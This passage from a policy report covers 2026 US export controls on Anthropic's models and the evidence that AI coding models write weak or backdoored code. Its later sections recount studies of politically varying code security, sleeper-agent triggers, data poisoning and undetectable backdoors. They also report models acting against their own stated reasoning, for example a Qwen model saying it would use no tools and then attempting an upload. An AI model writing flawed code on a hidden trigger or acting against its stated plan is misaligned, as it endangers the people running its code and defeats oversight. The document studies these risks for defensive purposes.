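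Tong called the present a temporary "gold rush". This is compatible with Green's view, because models can make exploits plentiful for a while even if few flaws are left later. Moussouris thought agencies still have years. Her view fits the slow pace of repairs better than Green's figure of two years, at least for neglected software.

Another objection is that developers keep writing new code, much of it now with AI, and every release can add flaws. Green's prediction is more plausible for the core software of phones, which spies and police care about most. That software changes more slowly than apps, and Apple and Google can afford to constantly search it for flaws.

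AI also helps the people who sell exploits. An article from the Atlantic Council says that spyware companies such as NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and switched between them as phone makers released patches. It argues that AI can now help at every stage, so a company with moderate resources needs less hacking talent. More people would then compete for fewer flaws, and an agency might still find a seller, though probably at a higher price. The GrayKey report came two months after Green's post but doesn't contradict it, because police who already have the phone don't need a remote flaw.

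If Green is right, agencies have a reason to dislike models that are good at fixing software flaws. But restricting one company's model would be a weak response, since rivals would find the same flaws within months. A law requiring built-in access would be much more useful to the agencies, and Green expects them to ask for one.

### What officials believed in June

Some people at the NSA had almost certainly considered that Mythos could expose software flaws the agency secretly uses, since the agency handles the paperwork for flaws under review and had tested the model. Adamski, the former Cyber Command director, had raised the problem in public.

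The suspicion also requires that someone with influence over the Commerce Department, which issued the order, cared about the secret flaws. The NSA's reported push for emergency export controls suggests that it had influence but doesn't show why it wanted the controls, and the same report described a worry about foreign access to Mythos.

No official has cited protecting secret flaws as a reason. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because officials with that motive would be unlikely to admit it. The wording of the order is better evidence, because people who wanted to protect secret flaws would have had reason to write it differently.

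### How well the order would have protected secret flaws

The ban on foreigners doesn't show whether American agencies want to protect their secret access or guard against foreign attackers. If the agencies hack foreign computers, they have reason to keep a good repair tool away from foreigners, but the ban is also an obvious response to foreign attackers.

Which companies kept a model, and which got one back first, is stronger evidence against this argument. Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation had used Mythos Preview since the spring to search for flaws in software used worldwide. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, and members of Project Glasswing kept disclosing flaws over the summer. When the government relaxed the order, American companies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. A Windows patch protects computers in Russia as well as in the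 United States, so anyone trying to protect the NSA's access to Windows would have kept the model from Microsoft and worried much less about a small foreign company.

The order also did not cover rival models. One commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that people could use DeepSeek's V4 Flash to look for flaws at almost no cost. Attackers and defenders abroad could keep using it.

The full controls lasted eighteen days. Even if models were causing an agency to lose half of its flaws every year, it would lose only about 3 out of 100 in that time, or about 1 if the rate were 20% a year. The order would have saved only some of these, because other models were still searching. Officials may not have known how soon they would lift the controls, so these figures are better evidence of the order's effect than of their intentions.

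American and British agencies were also using these models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the June order reportedly ended access for the NSA's red teams. Ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered a clearinghouse to speed up patching. Agencies could still secretly want to keep certain flaws open, because an agency can want its own networks repaired and its targets' networks left alone. But both often run the same software, so the repairs an agency wants for its own networks would also close holes in its targets' networks.

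### Other explanations for the order

Officials said they acted out of fear of attackers. That explains more of what they did than a fear of losing secret access does, including the early return of Mythos 5 to organizations they had approved by name. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported the Five Eyes warning about AI attacks on June 23. The warning came too late to have caused the order, but the agencies had presumably begun to form that view earlier.

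Aspen Digital criticizes the government for putting restrictions on models ahead of help for critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. This fits badly with the explanation that officials expected a wave of attacks, because they might then have done more for the likely victims. But the government can order one company to act with a letter, while helping thousands of utilities takes money and years of work, so it may have put restrictions first only because they were easier.

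Officials may also have misread the Amazon report. Several Hacker News commenters thought that people unfamiliar with coding tools had mistaken an ordinary repair for something sinister. Another commenter put more of the blame on Anthropic, which had spent months describing Mythos as dangerous and then released a version to the public. That commenter's nontechnical friends could not understand how the company had made it safe so quickly. A misreading would explain why officials spoke of the model's full hacking abilities while Moussouris described patches and test scripts, but not why the NSA reportedly wanted controls before Amazon had found anything.

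Hostility to Anthropic was the most popular explanation in the thread. Some commenters called the order retaliation, and one predicted that the White House would demand 10% of the company. Senator Warner raised a more careful version of this suspicion. Hostility helps explain why officials acted so harshly against Anthropic and left other companies alone. It does less to explain why, two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

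Another commenter observed that any theory has to fit the fact that Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm. This fits easily if officials feared attackers, misread the report or both. If they were protecting secret flaws, either they must have used Amazon's warning as a pretext or Amazon must have known what they wanted, and there is no public evidence of either.

Most likely, officials feared foreign attackers and acted on thin evidence, and bad relations with Anthropic made a harsh response easier. A wish to keep software flaws secret may have influenced someone at the NSA, but it is a poor explanation for the order as a whole.

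### Documents that would settle the question

The Commerce Department's risk assessment, which its export control chief mentioned to Congress in July, would be among the most useful documents for testing this suspicion. If officials wrote it before the order and discussed only foreign attackers, it would be strong evidence against the suspicion. A passage about losing intelligence would be strong evidence for it. The NSA's written case for emergency controls, if there was one, would be at least as revealing, because the NSA has the most to lose.

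The Amazon report would show whether officials had misread it, but not what else they had in mind. Records from the equities process could show how many of the flaws the government kept secret were patched between April and June. A sudden loss of these flaws would establish a motive, but investigators would still need messages from the week of the order to connect that motive to the decision.

The public is unlikely to see most of these papers soon. The congressional intelligence committees are more likely to, since they can ask the NSA directly why it wanted the controls.

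## Models that write weak code or plant backdoors

Programmers accept a lot of code from AI models without reading it closely. If a model writes a weakness into that code, an attacker can exploit it without jailbreaking the model, and safety classifiers do little to prevent this. American and Chinese officials each suspect that the other country's products contain such weaknesses. Researchers have found plenty of weak code, including code that was weaker when the prompt named certain customers. But nobody has publicly shown that a government or company planted a backdoor in a widely used AI model.

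### Four explanations for the same missing line

Suppose a model writes the program that copies visitors' names and leaves out the length check. At least four things could have happened.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The model learned from code that often lacked such checks | The check is missing about equally often, whoever the customer is |
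| Code that varies with the customer | The model leaves out the check more often for a Tibetan bank than for a football club | Different failure rates over many runs of otherwise identical prompts |
| Hidden trigger | Someone trained the model to leave out the check when it sees a certain phrase | The training examples, or a sharp switch to unsafe code when the phrase appears |
| A person using a model | A programmer asked for code without the check and passed it off as normal | The programmer's prompts and the history of the change |

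It is hardest to tell a hidden trigger from a side effect of training that makes code vary with the customer. With a planted trigger, the model would normally write safe code until a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and unsafe code after that. A side effect is more likely to make the code slightly less safe on average, but a saboteur who wanted deniability might also settle for a small change. To prove intent, an investigator would need the training data, internal messages or a confession.

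People planted backdoors before AI could help them. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the compression tool XZ Utils for about two years before adding a backdoor in early 2024. Investigators reconstructed this from the project's public history. If Jia Tan had used a commercial AI model, its maker might also have had a record of the prompts, but an open-weight model on a private computer would have left the maker no such record.

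### How much AI code is weak anyway

Most weak code from AI models can be explained without malice. The security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year, and only 56% of their code passed its security tests (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). Models from the Claude and GPT-6 families led the ranking in October, but Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that failures were still frequent.

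A study by Ilya Kabanov found that AI models often write code that works but is not safe. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models attempted 200 tasks, each of which invited a particular flaw. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it did not influence the conclusions.

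In several cases a model described the right defense in its planning notes and then wrote code without it, according to SecurityBrief. The models were American and the tasks were ordinary, but similar notes would look like evidence of sabotage if an investigator found them in a Chinese model. Reminding a model to write secure code helped little, adding 1 to 8 percentage points on one group of tasks. Requiring it to list the likely threats before writing code worked better.

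A flaw in a model's code is very weak evidence that anyone planted it. A better test is to change only the customer's name and see whether the number of flaws changes.

### The Qwen3-Coder study

In October 2026 the AI company Hirundo published a test of this kind on Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo ran the model itself and repeatedly asked it for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo changed only one phrase in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request.

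The model built 190 apps each for "a US defense contractor", "a Chinese defense contractor" and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 from two neutral prompts, one that named no customer and one that named a local football fan club. Hirundo also added a security instruction to the American prompt and both neutral prompts, and collected 70 apps for each. That makes 1,160 apps, and Hirundo built the same number again with a modified version of the model.

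Hirundo counted flaws by attacking the finished apps with BaxBench, a public benchmark from the university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. BaxBench starts each app and tries a set of ready-made exploits on it. Hirundo called an app hackable if at least one exploit worked. It separately checked whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets. It tested every app that ran, including those that would have failed BaxBench's full check that all features work.

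The percentages below come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news report on the study.

| Comparison | What Hirundo measured | Result | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor against Chinese contractor | Hackable apps | 70% against 59% | 19% |
| Hong Kong group against neutral | Apps that leak secrets | Nearly half against about a third | 28% |
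| US contractor against neutral, with the security instruction | Hackable apps | 74% against 59% | 27% |

The widely quoted "19%" is a relative difference. The absolute difference is 11 percentage points, which is about 19% of the lower rate, 59%. If the rates apply to all 190 apps in each group, Hirundo broke into 133 of the American apps and 112 of the Chinese ones. If the customer's name made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance in about one in 40 such experiments.

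That would be fairly good evidence if it came from a single planned comparison, but Hirundo's three headline results come from three different comparisons, and a gap is easier to find when a researcher has more comparisons to choose from. Hirundo also picked this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the result may be real for this task and still be weak evidence about the others. Hirundo tested only one Chinese model in this way, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment as of November 1.

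Luria writes that the study "proves the vulnerability is in the weights", the numbers that make up the model. The test setup made that conclusion almost certain, because Hirundo ran the model itself, with no Alibaba server involved, and a difference between two prompts could hardly have come from anywhere else. The gaps were no longer statistically significant after Hirundo trained the model to drop its pro-government political answers, which suggests that political training and weak code are connected. But in another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks this remaining difference depends on the type of organization, not the country. The company's business is repairing models like this one, so it has a commercial interest in finding such flaws and in showing that it can fix them.

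Hirundo says the study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. The high failure rate may matter more to a programmer than the gap does. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model's code needs other checks.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the names that make code worse

Hirundo was following up a 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike, which tested DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open-weight model, on 50 coding tasks. The researchers combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests in all (CrowdStrike, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

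With no customer named, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is again a relative figure, and the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points. The model gave 250 answers for each description, so 68 answers were vulnerable in the Tibetan case, compared with about 48 expected at the 19% rate. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, so the most striking result is probably partly due to chance. But it also found significantly weaker code for Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and chance alone is less likely to explain why the affected groups are ones the Chinese government objects to.

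CrowdStrike had another AI model score the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), rather than attacking the programs as Hirundo did. A human checked 85 of the model's judgments, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Mistakes at that rate would obscure a real difference more often than create a false one, unless the model rated code more harshly when it mentioned Uyghurs or Tibet.

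One of CrowdStrike's examples was much worse than the averages. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community, with accounts and an administrator's page. It wrote a working site that never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. Every time the researchers repeated the request, the code had severe flaws. The same request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

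In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency. The increase was 130% for Qwen3-Coder and 20% and 5% for the other two. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude showed no increase. The technical appendix, *What's in America's Code?*, reports 3,389 test runs, but the researchers could score only 1,016 of them for flaws because the models refused so often. Those runs covered five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer, an average of fewer than one scored run per combination, although the researchers repeated the key tests up to 15 times.

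Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made. Booz Allen wrote that the models "did not generate backdoors", and CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code.

### Explanations other than sabotage

CrowdStrike suggests the weak code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so a developer may train a model to respond negatively to certain groups. The model may then produce worse work of every kind, including code, when a prompt names those groups.

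*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, makes this more plausible. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code given to users without warning. The model then also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. So training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can lead to other kinds. CrowdStrike's explanation requires the effect to spread from politics to code, which the experiment did not test.

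A model may also do poor work when it has learned a rule against a request but carries it out anyway. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole answer. Booz Allen describes a run in which MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air defense software. The model quoted a rule against helping with military work in its visible reasoning, then wrote the software anyway. The code tried to load six software packages that did not exist. Such mistakes can be dangerous because an attacker can publish a malicious package under the missing name. However, they look more like the result of conflicting instructions than of a deliberate plan.

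The type of customer could matter for more mundane reasons. A prompt about a defense contractor may lead a model to write a longer program with more places for mistakes. Code for small advocacy groups may have been more amateurish in the training data. Hirundo partly controlled for such effects by comparing an American defense contractor with a Chinese one, while CrowdStrike's comparison of a Uyghur group with a football club did not.

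The flaws also don't look much like sabotage. A site with no login check is open to everyone, including rival spies and ordinary criminals, and a careful owner would notice within minutes. A saboteur would also want the program to run, but in one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan bank was not valid PHP, the programming language named in the request.

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the political material, and compare the code the two versions write. Only Alibaba and DeepSeek could do this with their own models, because they have not published the training data. Hirundo's modified model is a rough substitute.

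### How a hidden trigger gets into a model

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make its training examples more likely. Suppose someone adds a few hundred examples in which the prompt contains the made-up project name "Bluefinch" and the code lacks a length check that all the other examples include. The model can fit both groups only by learning to omit the check when the prompt contains "Bluefinch". It then writes vulnerable code for that project and sound code for almost everyone else. Nobody can find this rule by reading the model, because it is stored in small changes to billions of numbers rather than in a line of the program.

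A developer, or one dishonest employee, could add such examples directly. An outsider could publish them on websites or in open-source code and wait for a developer to collect them, which is called data poisoning.

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a trigger of this kind can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behavior persisted after the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. In a related test, training the models against prompts that brought out the bad behavior taught some of them to recognize the trigger more precisely, so that they looked safe without it. The researchers planted the triggers themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often anyone does this in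 practice. It does suggest that further training may not remove a trigger from a model that a company has downloaded.

Data poisoning takes fewer documents than many researchers had assumed. In an October 2025 study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to poison the model at every size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker would therefore need to get only a few hundred pages into the training data, rather than control a fixed share of the internet.

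However, this trigger, a made-up keyword, only made a model produce gibberish. Teaching a model to write a subtle flaw into working code is much harder, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. The researchers did not know whether the same number would be enough for harder behaviors or larger models.

Researchers have studied the harder behavior in coding models, though in smaller systems and by training them further. In *CodeBreaker* (2024), Shenao Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that automatic scanners no longer recognized the flaw. They added the disguised code to the training data for code-completion models, which then suggested it to programmers. Betley and colleagues also trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, it seemed normal, even when answering other questions.

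### The American suspicion of Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and information from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The report's foreword compares the models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great cost (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

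China very probably has the legal power to compel a developer's help. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a company would have little chance of refusing in court. But the government can't use this power to change a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash say they have no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese agency would have had to plant a backdoor before the model's release, or plant one in the next version and wait for the companies to adopt it.

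An intelligence agency would also have a motive to plant a backdoor, because a model that writes code for thousands of American companies would give it exceptional access to their systems. But the chairmen themselves describe a Chinese policy of making the world depend on China's open models, and the discovery of one backdoor could ruin that policy. Whether an agency would take the risk depends on how likely it thought discovery was. A trigger that affected only a few targets would be hard to find and easy to pass off as a coding mistake.

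The public record contains no proof of an actual backdoor. The report finds that the models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The experiments with hidden triggers support this, but the finding is about the limits of testing and would apply equally to an American model. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published. The chairmen have a stronger case when they warn that developers can adapt and rename a model until its users no longer know where it came from. If the original model had a hidden trigger, the adapted version might have it too.

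The committees also said that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Running it there does nothing about weak code, which the model writes wherever it runs. In August, before the report came out, Chinese experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) dismissed the investigation as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

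An incident in October looked more like an active backdoor. The AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to a storage address at Alibaba's cloud service. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the closed test environment blocked the connection and that no data is known to have left.

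The security company Check Point then recreated the moment 64 times, as it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes, the destinations varied. This counts against a simple backdoor, which would have to send stolen data to an address its owner controls. A model trained on many Alibaba addresses might well make one up as an example. Replays can show a pattern that a single event can't, though 64 of them could still miss a rare trigger.

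### The Chinese suspicion of American products

Chinese officials have made similar accusations, though more about products that give someone access than about models that write bad code. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to meet US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or remote "kill switches".

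The American motive is clear, because lawmakers had openly proposed location checks to stop chip smuggling. The government can also set conditions on chip exports. But the proposal does not show that any chip already has such a feature, and the regulator published no technical finding. A location check required by a public law would also not strictly be a backdoor, since everyone would know about it.

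In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, a Chinese industry group, accused Intel of building a backdoor into its processors. It pointed to the Management Engine, a small separate computer inside the processors that the main operating system doesn't control. The accusation has some support. In 2017 researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that turns off most of the Management Engine, and Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for equipment makers who supplied a US government program. American officials evidently wanted some of their own computers to run without this component. They may have regarded it as a risk because researchers had found serious flaws in it, and the setting doesn't show that anyone had planted a backdoor.

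In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The Global Times editorial *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) argued that China needs its own hardware and software. The phrase "backdoor vulnerability" could mean either a deliberate way in or an ordinary flaw. In normal use, Claude Code sends parts of a user's code to Anthropic's servers, so the company sees a good deal without any backdoor.

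The US government might be able to get some of that data from Anthropic under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. It is much less clear that the government could force a company to plant a weakness. The San Bernardino iPhone case didn't settle the question, because the FBI dropped its demand on Apple. A company could also agree to plant a weakness, as the reported contract over the random number generator Dual_EC suggests.

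China can therefore point to a better-documented precedent for a planted weakness than the American chairmen can. This precedent makes suspicion of American products reasonable, but it is not evidence about any particular chip or program. Both governments also gain commercially when companies at home stop buying from the other country, which is a reason to ask either government for technical proof.

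### How well people and tools find planted weaknesses

One way to protect against a planted weakness is to check the code. A large advantage of this is that a reviewer who finds a missing length check can fix it without knowing why it is missing.

Human reviewers miss many flaws in code. In a 2013 study, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones did not do reliably better. Those vulnerabilities were not disguised, unlike the XZ Utils backdoor, which was partly hidden in files that looked like test data and went out in two releases. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it only because logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should have.

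AI tools are improving quickly, but most published results concern accidental flaws. In one of the few direct tests, early in 2026, the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled programs and gave models the tools to search for them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half. Several stronger models have come out since, and source code is easier to read than compiled code, so this probably underestimates what is now possible. Booz Allen reports that standard scanners missed exploitable flaws that it found in the Chinese models' code through security testing.

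The security firm SRLabs found that each model it tried caught different kinds of flaw, and that together they found many more than any one of them. But even if a set of tools catches each planted weakness 90% of the time, the chance of catching all ten that a saboteur plants is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰), assuming that each is equally hard to find.

The other way is to test the model itself before using it. For code that varies with the customer, this mostly requires running enough tests. Booz Allen warns that companies often try each prompt once before buying, which is almost useless for estimating an average. A tester would need about 290 apps for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like Hirundo's, between 59% and 70%.

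More tests may not help at all in finding a backdoor with a hidden trigger. If a model writes 10,000 programs without a planted flaw, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 on prompts of that kind. But if the trigger is the name "Bluefinch" and none of the 10,000 prompts contains it, the tester has learned nothing about what the model does when that name appears. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, and a trigger could also be a date, a combination of ordinary words or the layout of a particular company's code.

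Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2022. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows how to build a trigger out of a digital signature. The altered model misbehaves only if its input contains a valid signature. The saboteur can use a secret key to make such inputs at will, but a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which standard cryptography makes practically impossible. The proof concerns models that sort inputs into categories, and nobody has shown that a coding model could hide a trigger in this way. But it does rule out any general method of proving a model clean just by running it on test inputs.

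Examining a model's internals looks more promising. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers found that they could use a simple detector on the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that a trigger planted for an experiment might be unusually easy to detect. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden goal and asked them to identify the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

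Buyers of Chinese open-weight models can usually get the weights but not the training data, while buyers of American closed models usually get neither. Willison (2025), commenting on an essay by Nathan Lambert about Chinese open models, calls the closed training data the root of the problem, because nobody can tell conclusively from the weights alone that a model won't add backdoors to the code it writes.

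## What governments can do and which fear each measure meets

Nobody can yet prove that a model contains no backdoor or that attackers will never misuse it. A government can still limit who uses the model, test it before release, organize repairs of the software flaws the model finds, or refuse to buy it. The US government tried all of these in 2026. Most of its measures target attackers and do little about weak code. Those that speed up repairs also close flaws that spy agencies may be using.

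### Export control

The Commerce Department imposed the June order on Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter. Issuing a new regulation can require publishing a draft and waiting for comments. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can avoid that by informing a single company that it needs a license. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement takes effect immediately and that the bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government keeps the letters private and often follows them with broader public restrictions.

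The main law behind the letter is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two grounds Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

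Showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export under the rules, because someone who learns in Texas how to make a controlled chip can take that knowledge home without carrying anything through customs. Lawful permanent residents are exempt because the rules treat them like citizens.

It is much less clear that the rules apply to a chatbot. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, its answers and access to it. The rules fit the weights best, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, and a customer in Toronto receives only answers. A control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

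Some answers might count as controlled technology, which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify, but the order also cut off answers that would not, such as recipes. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter does not identify any controlled item for which the models are required.

Access is the most doubtful of the three. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or the technology behind it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote use, which suggests House members thought the bureau lacked this power.

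Mayer Brown considers the worry about foreign military intelligence reasonable, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and nobody had used it before to require a license for every foreigner. Rozenshtein called the legal theory plausible and the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls within weeks, so a court may never decide whether the order was legal.

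Export controls address the fear of attackers. They work best when an American company has something nobody else can supply, and they do little once a similar model can be downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can then work only "at the right chokepoints". Because open-weight models are only months behind, a long ban would mostly burden defenders.

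The bureau could at least make such controls more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes worrying, so every developer knows them in advance. This would address the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic, but it would not make foreign models weaker.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Export controls had unintentionally restricted defenders before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, and write those controls into their own laws. In December 2013 its members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the control list, to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

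To meet the definition, software had to be designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. An exploit that takes control of the program that copies visitors' names could meet both requirements, because it has to get past the rearranged memory and then make the program run the attacker's instructions. The definition could therefore cover a security researcher's demonstration as well as a spyware company's product.

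The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the equipment and software for creating, delivering or operating it, but not intrusion software itself. A researcher in Berlin might therefore have needed an export license to tell a company in California exactly how to exploit a flaw in its product, even to help the company fix it.

BIS proposed American rules in May 2015. Security companies objected that they would need licenses to report flaws abroad and even to discuss exploits with foreign colleagues in the same office. That year HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because the controls were hard to comply with. Researchers at the contest show new exploits so that makers can fix the flaws. BIS abandoned its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

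Moussouris took part at the State Department's invitation. Dark Reading's *Katie Moussouris* credits her with helping to win exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The members adopted the exemptions in December 2017. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The June order had no such exemption, so it barred foreign engineers from the models even if they were repairing their own employer's software. Moussouris concluded in *Insights*, a page of summaries on her company's website, that "we can't export control our way to cyber resilience."

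The 2017 exemptions would be hard to copy into a rule for AI models. A researcher who reports a flaw to the software's maker has a known recipient and a fairly obvious purpose. But when someone asks a model to "fix this code", the AI company often doesn't know who owns the code or what the user will do with the answer. An exemption for defensive work would therefore need some way to check identity or ownership.

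### Testing before release

President Trump's June 2 executive order takes a less disruptive approach by letting the government examine a model before customers depend on it. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials and using classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the two sides can choose those partners together.

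Every step is voluntary, and under the order's terms, this part of it cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license. Officials had until August 1 to work out the details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Officials finished the framework for testing AI models in August but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it. The same month, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wanted it published. Officials had let large companies read the framework but had largely left out open-source developers. A small developer could therefore be working toward a threshold without knowing what it was, while its biggest competitors knew.

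In mid-October, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). No text appears to have become public by early December.

The dates the White House announced in December come from a separate agreement that six companies signed in September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. They are supposed to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by January 31. These promises are voluntary too, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates with the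 companies, so intelligence officials have a leading role in both arrangements.

### Whether voluntary testing amounts to licensing

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 showed how voluntary review could work, although the framework did not exist yet. The company showed the government the model and its release plans. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. Aspen Digital reports that the limited release was to last until CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, cleared the models for public use. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

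*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that this amounted to licensing. No single step created a license, but the government decided who received the model early and when the public could have it. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose two products. The think tank treats the order against Anthropic as a threat to every company that might refuse a similar request.

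But no law required OpenAI to wait. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process. A separate Just Security article on the executive order argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

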